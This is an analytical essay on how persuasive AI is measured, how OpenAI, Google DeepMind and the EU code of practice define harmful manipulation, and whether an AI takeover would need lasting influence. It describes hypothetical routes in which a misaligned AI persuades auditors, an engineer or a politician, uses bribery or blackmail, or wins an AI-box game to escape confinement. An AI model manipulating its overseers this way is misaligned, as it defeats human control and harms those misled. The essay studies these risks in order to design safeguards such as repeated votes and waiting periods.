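People sometimes comply without hearing any argument. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans watched 20 coins disappear from a screen, one per second. They could press a button at any time and keep 10 cents for each coin left. The rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed, which cost them $1.20. There was no penalty for breaking the rule, and following it helped nobody.

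Among people told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those told that another survey participant had chosen it. People therefore seem about as likely to obey an instruction from an AI as one from a stranger. However, the rule appeared in the researchers' instructions, so many participants may have been obeying the researchers.

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued a choice that an AI had steered. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the share did not differ significantly between those the chatbot had tried to persuade and the rest. The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced active persuasion, so roughly one in seven of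 those who had kept a book gave it up.

Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that people had not merely gone along with the chatbot. That is a fair reading for those who kept their book, but about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. Most participants seem to have cared little about which book they chose, so the study is weak evidence that a chatbot can steer choices that matter to people.

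The second offer also gave people a chance to reverse their decision. One-time compliance is most useful to a persuader when the action is final or nobody reconsiders it in time. If there were a waiting period before a decision took effect, the persuasion would have to last through it.

### Costly, risky and professional decisions

These experiments show that an AI can get people to sign a petition or give away a small sum, but not how often it could get someone to give up a month's salary, take a serious legal risk or break a rule at work. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the £1 donation in their study as consequential but low-stakes, and say that effects may differ for large or recurring gifts.

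The 2025 petition experiment offers a little evidence on whether the AI's effect holds when more money is at stake, because the researchers randomly varied the bonus from 50p to £4. The AI raised donations by 8p on average and by 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. If the four bonus groups were the same size, the increase was roughly 5% of the smaller bonuses and 4% of the larger ones, so it was only slightly smaller as a share of the bonus when the stakes were higher. But even £4 is a small amount, and participants had only just received it.

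Vaccination is a more serious decision. The chatbot that Hou and colleagues tested increased HPV vaccinations and bookings, even though most families in China pay for the vaccine themselves. However, most of the parents were already willing to vaccinate.

Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found something similar among people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong. Over three months, 15 of the 45 people with access to a flu vaccine chatbot got vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 in another group. Everyone counted as vaccinated had a receipt. Measured attitudes in the chatbot group did not change. The study was small and did not assign people to groups at random, so the difference may have had other causes. Flu vaccines were also free.

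Together, the petition results and the vaccine studies suggest that AI may be better at getting people to do something they already favour than at getting reluctant people to do something burdensome. If so, these results are a poor guide to how people would respond to requests they have good reason to refuse.

None of the experiments asked people to make a decision as part of their job. A bank employee who approves a transfer, or an engineer who gives someone access to a computer system, may have to follow written rules, get a colleague's agreement and explain the decision later. They could lose their job for a mistake. A volunteer deciding what to do with a £1 bonus has no such reasons for caution, so the donation results probably overstate how easily an AI could get someone to approve something risky at work.

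Routine could have the opposite effect, because someone who approves dozens of similar requests a day may not think hard about any of them. A persuader may then only need to make a request look ordinary. The coin experiment shows that many people follow a pointless instruction even when it costs them money, but it doesn't show whether they would follow one that broke their employer's rules.

Researchers can't easily test the most serious cases. Akbulut and colleagues used fictitious financial funds and supplements because, they note, causing participants real harm would be unethical. A simulated workplace could come closer if employees handled realistic requests under their usual rules without knowing which ones came from an AI. Such a test would also need to measure how many people check with a colleague before acting, since a persuader who needs only one action can still fail if the person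 asks someone else first.

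## How developers and regulators define dangerous persuasion

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Some also test how well it can persuade people, and under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers should always assess the risk of manipulation. To act on the results, companies need a persuasion threshold, the level of persuasive ability at which they judge a model to pose a severe risk.

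A threshold for dangerous persuasion could specify how long a change of mind must last, whether the AI has repeated contact with people, whether people act differently, and how important their decisions are. The official definitions cover behaviour, and most cover the importance of the decision, but none sets a minimum duration.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

In 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, and OpenAI graded models in each category from low to critical. For persuasion, a medium-risk model could write roughly as persuasively as a typical human author, and a high-risk model could be as persuasive as a national political candidate or a major media outlet. A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

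The critical level required action but not a lasting change in belief. Someone who gave away their savings and regretted it the next day would still have acted against their interests.

OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium level by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, a way to measure the capability, and potential for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

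OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but did not specify which ones it fails. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and laws for tracing where AI content comes from. It already bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

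The fifth criterion is the closest OpenAI comes to a rule about duration, but it applies to the harm rather than the belief. If people believe a false rumour for a week, a correction may undo most of the damage, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover even if the victim realises the mistake an hour later.

The 2025 framework still covers one form of persuasion. OpenAI studies "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, and its definition of this ability includes "successful social engineering attacks". These attacks trick people into actions such as revealing a password, so they usually need the target to comply only once.

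In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the new document does include harmful manipulation, which it defines as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference.

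OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand.

Monitoring makes sense for detecting influence operations, since OpenAI can look for groups of accounts working together. It's a poor way to find out whether persuasion lasts, because a user's chat history rarely shows what they believe a month later.

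### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its own (Google DeepMind, 2025). The definition in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and be likely to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI.

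In Google DeepMind's definition, "interactions" could mean several conversations over weeks or several messages in one sitting. The definition does not specify how many points beliefs must move, how many people must change their minds or how long the change must last. Google DeepMind describes the level as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

The company does consider time when it recommends how well developers should protect such a model from theft. It argues against very costly security partly because manipulation has a "lower velocity of harm" and because society can defend itself. This argument is reasonable for a campaign that slowly shifts public opinion, but less so for a chatbot that needs only an afternoon to persuade an official to approve something dangerous.

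The level also applies only to misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate others. Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for models that act against their developers' wishes, based on stealth and situational awareness, not persuasion.

### How Google DeepMind tested it

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 participants in Britain. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers measured participants' opinions before and after, and checked whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

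Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was not close to its alert threshold, an early warning set slightly below the capability level. The comparison with the older model only weakly supports that conclusion. At most 421 people talked to each model, so the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points, and even if the two models are equally persuasive, both could be dangerous.

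The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues covered public policy, finance and health in three countries. Participants exchanged at least five messages with the model in one session. The researchers counted how many people had strengthened their view or crossed the midpoint of the 0 to 100 scale. Under this rule, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a reversed belief, but a move from 10 to 45 does not.

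Akbulut and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after the chat with the odds after the cards, so they depend on how persuasive the cards are. If the AI reverses 30% of opponents' views and the cards reverse 20%, the odds ratio is about 1.7. If the cards also reversed 30%, it would be 1, even though the AI would be just as persuasive. The researchers think this may partly explain the model's weaker results on health, where the cards were unusually effective.

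The results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in Britain alone can't show that a model is below the threshold everywhere.

The study measured actions as well as beliefs, which brings it closer to the official definition than most persuasion experiments. But although the topics were important, participants had little at stake. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds, then decided whether to risk a real bonus of about $1. The study included no later survey to test whether any of the changes lasted.

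### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Act's rules for these models become enforceable in 2026 for new models and 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

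The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines the risk as making it possible to strategically distort "human behaviour or beliefs" across large populations or among "high-stakes decision-makers". It particularly emphasizes "multi-turn interactions" (exchanges of several messages) and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

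Google DeepMind's threshold requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, while the European definition refers to "behaviour or beliefs", so either is enough. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI mainly affected the actions of people who already supported the cause, and their attitudes changed little. A model that could have the same effect on voters or officials might meet the European definition but not Google DeepMind's threshold.

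The code's list of features that can contribute to a systemic risk also includes causing "persistent changes" that are very hard or impossible to reverse. As in OpenAI's criteria, this refers to how long the harm lasts, and harm can outlast the belief that led to it.

The European definition sets no threshold. Signatories must define their own measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document contains no such levels for manipulation, but it is only a summary, so OpenAI may have given regulators more detail. A taskforce of signatories has discussed which realistic scenarios should guide the testing, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

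| Definition | Duration of the change | Repeated contact | Behaviour | Importance of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 (critical level) | No | No | Yes | Partly: action against one's own interests |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No persuasion threshold | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, 2026 (no tiers) | No | No | Yes | Partly: elections and democratic processes |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No | Unclear: "interactions" | Yes, together with beliefs | Yes |
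| EU code of practice | No | Partly: several messages | Yes, or beliefs | Yes, or large populations |

### Why an average shift is not enough

Most of the experiments in earlier sections report how far the average participant moved on a 0-to-100 scale minutes after a chat. That number can't show whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds.

Suppose a chatbot tries to convince 1,000 accountants at different companies that a fraudulent invoice is genuine. Each starts with a confidence of 40 out of 100 and will pay only if their confidence reaches 80. The table shows two possible results.

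| Result | Confidence afterwards | Average shift | Invoices paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a little | 50 for all 1,000 | 10 points | 0 |
| A fifth move a lot | 90 for 200, 40 for 800 | 10 points | 200 |

A study that published only the average would report the same effect for both. The number of payments is more informative, but the harm also depends on their size. Two hundred payments of $20 total $4,000, while 200 payments of $6 million total $1.2 billion. If the whole fraud counts as a single incident, the larger total is above the $1 billion that OpenAI's 2026 framework gives as an example of severe harm.

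Whether duration matters depends on the companies' procedures. If the money leaves immediately, doubts the accountants have the next morning make no difference. If every payment needs a second confirmation a week later, the loss depends on how many of the 200 accountants are still convinced by then.

### Should a threshold include duration?

One reason to leave duration out is that measuring it takes a long time. In 2025, OpenAI said it was releasing models more often, so it needed tests it could run quickly, including automated ones. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including designing the test and analysing the results. A one-month follow-up would not fit within that minimum, and a ten-month follow-up might finish after the company had replaced the model.

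Follow-ups are also expensive, because detecting an effect that has mostly faded takes far more participants. Automated tests are cheaper but a poor substitute for studying people. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's policy messages with instructions to use them and in 8.8% without, yet the two versions often changed beliefs and behaviour about equally, so counting manipulative messages would have made the instructed version look much more dangerous than the other.

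Measuring how long the manipulation lasts raises a harder, ethical problem, because researchers would have to leave people misled for a month. That is hard to justify when the subject is their health or savings. Like the researchers whose AI argued for conspiracy theories, Akbulut and colleagues told participants the truth at the end of the session, using a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

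A minimum duration could also exclude real dangers. If a threshold counted only changes that lasted a month, it would miss a model that was extremely good at getting people to transfer money.

Measuring persuasion right after a conversation can still help rule out some risks. In nearly every follow-up so far, the effect was smaller than in the first survey, so a model that barely changes anyone's mind in one conversation is unlikely to have a large lasting effect through that conversation. This reasoning doesn't extend to months of regular use, because the effects of many conversations might add up.

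The case for including duration is strongest for the harms that OpenAI and the European code describe as threats to democracy, because voters have to stay persuaded until election day. The AI that out-argued champion debaters changed attitudes, but most of that effect was gone months later, so a test with no follow-up survey could greatly overstate this risk. Two models with the same immediate effect could also differ in how much of it lasts, and only a follow-up would show which is more dangerous.

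A company can run a follow-up without delaying a release by testing people's actions beforehand and surveying the same people again afterward. The European code already requires monitoring after release and lists support for outside research as one way to do it. Companies can also avoid misleading participants by having the model argue for true claims. That would show how long its honest persuasion lasts, though false beliefs might fade at a different rate.

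## Whether an AI takeover would require lasting influence

The official definitions of dangerous persuasion set no minimum duration, and whether that matters depends on how an AI could use persuasion to gain power. The worst case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. The fading found in most follow-ups would be a real protection if a takeover required millions of people to stay persuaded for months, but it would hardly matter if a takeover required only one person to agree for an afternoon.

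The argument that only lasting influence is dangerous goes like this:

1. An AI that cannot act alone needs people to act for it.
2. Those people have to keep acting, or act again and again, while others object.
3. They stop once they no longer agree.
4. An AI therefore needs lasting influence to take over, and brief agreement is not enough.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is true of some routes to a takeover and false of others.

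### How much help an AI would need

Tadepalli describes the concern as being about the period before an AI can act in the world on its own, when it could convince people to act for it. An AI without robots needs people to run power stations and replace broken servers. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post about how little persuasive ability a takeover might take, asked what such an AI would do with power if it couldn't run civilisation without humans. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace people, and only then take over. In that scenario, the false belief that AI is safe has to last for as long as people could still stop the robots, which might be years.

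An AI that can do more for itself needs less help from people, and may mainly need them not to interfere. Hackenburg and colleagues note that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers intended, could use persuasion on their auditors. An auditor who dismisses a warning helps the AI by not acting on it. But if new warnings keep arriving, the auditor has to dismiss those too, which takes either lasting trust or new persuasion each time.

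People can also help an AI without changing their minds. A commenter on the post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* points out that someone who only wants a thing done can use bribery or blackmail instead of convincing anyone that it is good. An AI that needs people's help and can pay for it may therefore get it regardless of what they believe.

### One irreversible decision

Some acts, like the donations to Save the Children, need doing only once. In a takeover, the equivalent might be an engineer letting an AI copy itself to computers outside the company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once someone switches on a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) without having solved the problem of controlling its goals, nobody can ever regain control, even if the person who switched it on later has doubts.

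*Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes five role-playing games, played for money, in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. Yudkowsky won three. The games illustrate how an AI could succeed without lasting influence, because a gatekeeper who agreed to release it lost even if they regretted the decision the next morning.

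The game is very weak evidence of how often a real AI would succeed. The results of the five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the gatekeepers knew they were not talking to a dangerous machine.

Few decisions are final the moment someone makes them. If the engineer's AI needs an hour to copy itself, the engineer has to stay persuaded for that hour, or at least stay quiet. If the access is useful only for a project that takes six months, colleagues have six months to notice and revoke it. The influence has to last as long as people can still undo the decision, which could be minutes or years.

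### When the belief fades but its effects continue

An arrangement can also outlive the belief that started it, partly because people keep returning to the AI. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that an AI can persuade people over the long term without permanently changing their minds in one conversation, as long as they trust it more than other advisers and come back to it "before the effect wears off". If someone consults an AI every morning, its influence only has to last until the next morning.

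How well an AI adviser could influence an official's decisions is unknown. The covert chatbot that had little effect over eight weeks had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas an adviser would discuss the relevant decisions with the official every day.

Public commitment is another reason a decision may outlast the belief behind it. A minister who has announced a policy on television, or a chief executive who has promised one to shareholders, can lose credibility by admitting a mistake. They may defend the decision long after they stop finding the argument for it convincing. None of the experiments described so far tested this over weeks or months. Public commitment could also work against an AI, because officials who have promised to keep a system under tight control would find it awkward to loosen that control.

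Institutional momentum could also keep an AI in use after people begin to doubt it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* cites a January 2026 announcement by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, that the AI model Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, with plans to make "all appropriate data" from military IT systems available. Nothing suggests that an AI persuaded anyone to do this, but the example shows how one decision can lead to years of daily contact with an AI, as budgets and habits form around it. An official who later had doubts would have to persuade many colleagues to reverse the decision. The post adds that people who distrust a very capable AI will work more slowly than people who trust it and may lose out to them, which would give even doubters a reason to keep using it.

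The claim that people stop once they no longer agree holds best for arrangements that need fresh approval to continue. If an arrangement continues by default, someone has to act to end it, and mild doubts may not be enough to make anyone do so.

### Two votes a month apart

A worked example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose an AI wants a committee of nine people to approve a proposal, and talks to each of them beforehand. The example rests on these assumptions:

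- Each member backs the proposal with a probability of 0.48, independently of the others. This is the share of initial opponents who supported a British policy position after talking with an AI in the experiments against champion debaters.
- A month later, each supporter still supports it with a probability of 0.4, which is close to the one-month retention in the earlier British experiments. Those experiments measured average movement on a scale, so the share of people who stay on one side could be higher or lower.
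- Nobody would have supported the proposal without the AI, nobody joins later, and the AI doesn't speak to the members again.

At least five of the nine members support the proposal about 45% of the time. At a second vote a month later, each member's probability of supporting it is 0.48 × 0.4, or 0.192, and a majority supports it only 1.6% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other decision rules.

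| Who has to agree | Approved at the first vote | Approved again a month later |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 48% | 19% |
| Both of two people | 23% | 3.7% |
| Five of nine | 45% | 1.6% |
| Seven of nine | 7.2% | 0.02% |

At the first vote, the committee is hardly safer than one person. A majority rule protects against a persuader who usually fails with each member, but here each member approves the proposal with probability 0.48, which is too close to a half for the rule to help much. If the probability were 0.6, the majority would approve the proposal 73% of the time, more often than a single person would. Most of the protection comes from voting twice or from requiring more than a bare majority.

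The 1.6% depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose 30% of people would have backed the proposal anyway and the AI raised this to 48%. If 40% of the increase lasts, support after a month is about 37%, and the second vote passes 21% of the time, compared with 10% if the AI had never been involved. Committee members also talk to each other, which could make their votes more alike. If all nine always voted the same way, then under the original assumptions the first vote would pass 48% of the time and the second 19%, the same as for one person.

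Changing who has to act makes as much difference. Suppose the proposal passed the first vote and stays in force unless the committee repeals it. After a month, an average of only 2.3 of the nine members still support it, but it survives if nobody calls a vote. If someone does, repeal succeeds 96% of the time when it takes five votes and 59% of the time when it takes seven. With the seven-vote rule, the proposal therefore survives about four times in ten with most of the committee against it.

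Repeated attempts by the AI also weaken the protection. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that an AI has to succeed only occasionally, while people may need to be vigilant all the time. In the example, an AI that made one new proposal a month would almost certainly win at least one vote within a year. If every proposal needed two votes, the AI would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one through. Both estimates assume that earlier failures don't make the committee suspicious, which favors the AI, since a committee that had rejected five strange proposals would probably start asking where they came from.

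### Waiting and hearing the other side

A waiting period protects a decision by giving the effects of persuasion time to fade, and it may not have to be long. Nobody has tested whether officials' opinions fade as quickly as parents' intentions did in the HPV trial, but if they do, waiting two weeks would help about as much as waiting a month.

But a delay also gives an AI time to talk to everyone again, so it protects best if the AI can't reach the decision-makers in the meantime or if someone else can argue the opposite case. Opposing arguments help even without a delay. If a critic lowered each member's probability of support from 0.48 to 0.35, the first vote would pass 17% of the time instead of 45%. The size of that reduction is hypothetical, but corrections in the conspiracy experiments did reverse an AI's persuasion within minutes.

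Making sure that the critic is independent is harder. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests giving AIs with conflicting goals the job of exposing each other's lies, and preventing copies of the same AI across a government from sharing one large memory. It presents neither as promising. The second AI might cooperate with the first, or might never see the relevant conversation. Even if it exposed a lie, the official could dismiss the lie as the kind of mistake AIs sometimes make, and carry on as before.

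Requiring two votes and a two-week wait also slows down good decisions, so these safeguards make most sense for the few steps that would be hard to undo, such as giving an AI control over its own security settings.

### A few powerful people

The experiments measured the average effect on thousands of paid volunteers. An attempt to gain power might target ten people, none of whom resembles a typical survey taker. The average is weak evidence of the effect on those people, and it isn't clear whether that effect would be larger or smaller.

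Powerful people have reasons to resist persuasion. Lobbyists approach them every day, they have staff who check claims, and they have a lot to lose from a bad decision. Barnes adds an evolutionary argument that applies to everyone. People who let strangers talk them into important actions would have lost out to people who didn't, so there are unlikely to be easy ways to talk someone into an important action in a short conversation when they have no reason to trust the speaker.

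A 14-minute chat with an unknown partner tests almost none of the advantages an AI adviser would have with someone who already knows it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* opens with a scenario in which an AI convinces a politician over a month that a longtime adviser is disloyal. It can do this because most of its advice has been excellent. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician's staff and a think tank also seem to confirm the accusation independently, but they rely on the same AI.

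One reader replied that human experts already advise politicians, often with their own agendas, such as exaggerating the threats in their field, and that their influence hasn't destroyed democracies. The reader expected AI advisers to be similar unless events became so hard to understand that leaders had to defer to the AI. The post's author answered that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers, and that leaders have so far done most of the thinking about whom to believe.

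The disagreement in this exchange depends on whether leaders will still be able to judge the advice they get. The reader thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for a leader who defers to an AI because it is usually right. In that case, what has to last is the leader's trust, which doesn't depend on remembering one good argument because every useful piece of advice renews it. The follow-up surveys asked about beliefs after a single conversation, so they give little idea of how fast such trust would fade.

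*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could work through human proxies and that the obvious first targets are the heads of AI companies, partly because people who expect AI to go well are more likely to end up in those jobs. The post offers no evidence that these executives are easier to persuade than anyone else. It also reports a friend's objection that people adapt to new tricks and push back, whereas a computer can be hacked suddenly. The post replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took power anyway, and that an AI could back several ambitious people and drop the ones who failed.

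The historical examples show that one person can gain enormous power, but they include only successes, and even according to the post, most people with such ambitions fail. A would-be dictator already wants power before any AI gets involved. An AI that helped such a person would need the partnership to last for years, but it might not have to change the person's mind about anything.

The average can also mislead because a persuader can look for the most persuadable person. Suppose 5% of people in a certain job would approve something they shouldn't after talking to a particular AI, and 20 people hold the job. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one would approve is 64%. If they work in ten fixed pairs and both members of a pair must agree, the chance falls to 2.5%. The 5% is made up, and the calculation assumes that nobody who refuses warns the others. But the example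 shows why requiring a second signature could reduce the risk more than making everyone slightly harder to persuade.

### Slow influence on whole societies

Three earlier works focus on whole societies more than on single decisions. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, imagines a loss of control in which no AI has to seek power. He describes the post, which is on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, as speculation. It covers tools such as chatbots, algorithms that choose what people read, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to write next. Political and religious movements would use these tools to keep their followers and win new ones, leaving the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. Societies would get worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risks from AI.

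Kokotajlo dates an AI takeover from the point when it can no longer be prevented, so a society that reasons badly could reach that point sooner. He expects society's reasoning to decline gradually and fairly modestly, and gives a 5% chance that this problem is more important than making AI systems pursue the right goals.

Small improvements in persuasion matter in this account because ideas spread from person to person. Kokotajlo's example is a tool that makes ideas replicate 10% more. If each believer passes an idea on to an average of 0.95 other people before losing interest, the idea slowly dies out. A 10% increase raises that number to 1.045, and the idea spreads. Duration matters for the same reason, because someone who loses interest twice as fast has half as long to tell anyone else.

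Barnes gives more specific requirements, describing three abilities that would each have to work on about half of people. The last column gives Barnes's probability that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, the ability becomes technically possible at least a year before AI can carry out long-term strategic plans. Barnes calls the numbers "very made-up".

| Ability | Effect on the person | Probability |
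|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | After one conversation of any length, trusts the AI above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, has an emotional bond with the AI, which influences their opinions like a charismatic partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Turns to the AI for advice and lets it filter the news | 30% |

The effects of even the most impressive of these abilities have to last only a few days, because people who trust the AI will return to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so the contact that Barnes imagined is now common. Such wide use doesn't show whether half of these people would trust a chatbot above every other source.

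Barnes also points out that data on lasting persuasion are harder to collect than data on immediate agreement. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending with a question about the person's opinion. But an AI trained on those answers would get better at producing immediate agreement, whether or not it lasted. Companies could measure lasting change by tracking what regular users say and do over several months.

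Barnes thinks persuasive AI, as a separate problem, is perhaps a tenth as great a threat as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The main fear about persuasive AI is that aggressively spreading ideologies would become locked in, possibly as stable authoritarian governments. Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess to show which side they are on. An authoritarian government could rely largely on the second kind, as long as people kept professing them, and wouldn't need everyone to be sincere.

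Burtell and Woodside (2023) discuss duration directly in *Artificial Influence*. They cite a 1953 book in which the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues warned that people can seem persuaded without any persistent change in their behaviour. Burtell and Woodside expect longer relationships to make AI more persuasive. Their example is Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose conversations averaged 23 turns in a study by its makers, compared with nine for text conversations between people. An AI can also contact someone as often as is most effective, which doctors and canvassers don't have time to do.

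Burtell and Woodside think the most dangerous effects come from changing attitudes, because attitudes are closer to what people do. In later petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions, which counts against relying on that link. But the worry about control doesn't depend on it. If AI systems became more persuasive than 99% of people, human beliefs could come to follow those of the machines, or of the few people who run them.

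They also describe a much faster possibility. New ideas usually spread from person to person, but an AI could speak to millions of people directly, and political institutions may not be ready for such a sudden change. This scenario depends less on lasting belief change than it seems to, because a government can stay in office for years after its voters change their minds. Reaching voters may be the harder part, since almost everyone who saw an advertisement for a political chatbot ignored it.

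### Which routes need lasting influence

The table sorts the routes by how long the influence has to last.

| Route | Who has to cooperate | How long the influence has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a step that people cannot undo | One person, or a majority at one meeting | Until the step is complete, possibly minutes |
| A sudden shift in an election | Many voters | Until they vote |
| An arrangement that needs regular renewal | Whoever votes on it each time | Through every vote, or with new persuasion before each one |
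| An arrangement that continues by default | Whoever approved it at the start | Until it starts; afterwards, only long enough to prevent a repeal |
| A trusted adviser to a leader | The leader and some of the staff | Trust has to last for months or years, but particular beliefs don't |
| A human proxy who seizes power | The proxy and many supporters | Years, though ambition or money may replace persuasion |
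| Gradual influence over a society | A large part of the public | Years, probably with constant contact |

The argument that an AI takeover would require lasting influence therefore doesn't hold in every case. The clearest exceptions are steps that people can't undo. An AI that was extremely good at winning brief agreement to such steps could be dangerous even if everyone it persuaded changed their minds within a week, so low retention in the follow-up surveys doesn't show that it would be safe.

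The argument that fading effects limit an AI's power is much stronger for slow influence over a society. If most of an effect disappears within a month and people rarely talk to the AI about the subject, a few conversations are unlikely to keep a large part of the public believing something new for years. The argument is weaker if contact is frequent, because an AI that people consult every day about everything might renew the effect as it fades.

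Between these extremes, how much protection people get when belief changes fade depends largely on rules they can choose. An AI company could require a second approval two weeks after the first before a model gets new powers, or make those powers expire unless someone renews them. Brief agreement would then not be enough. Without such a rule, the powers could stay in place even if everyone who approved them came to regret it.
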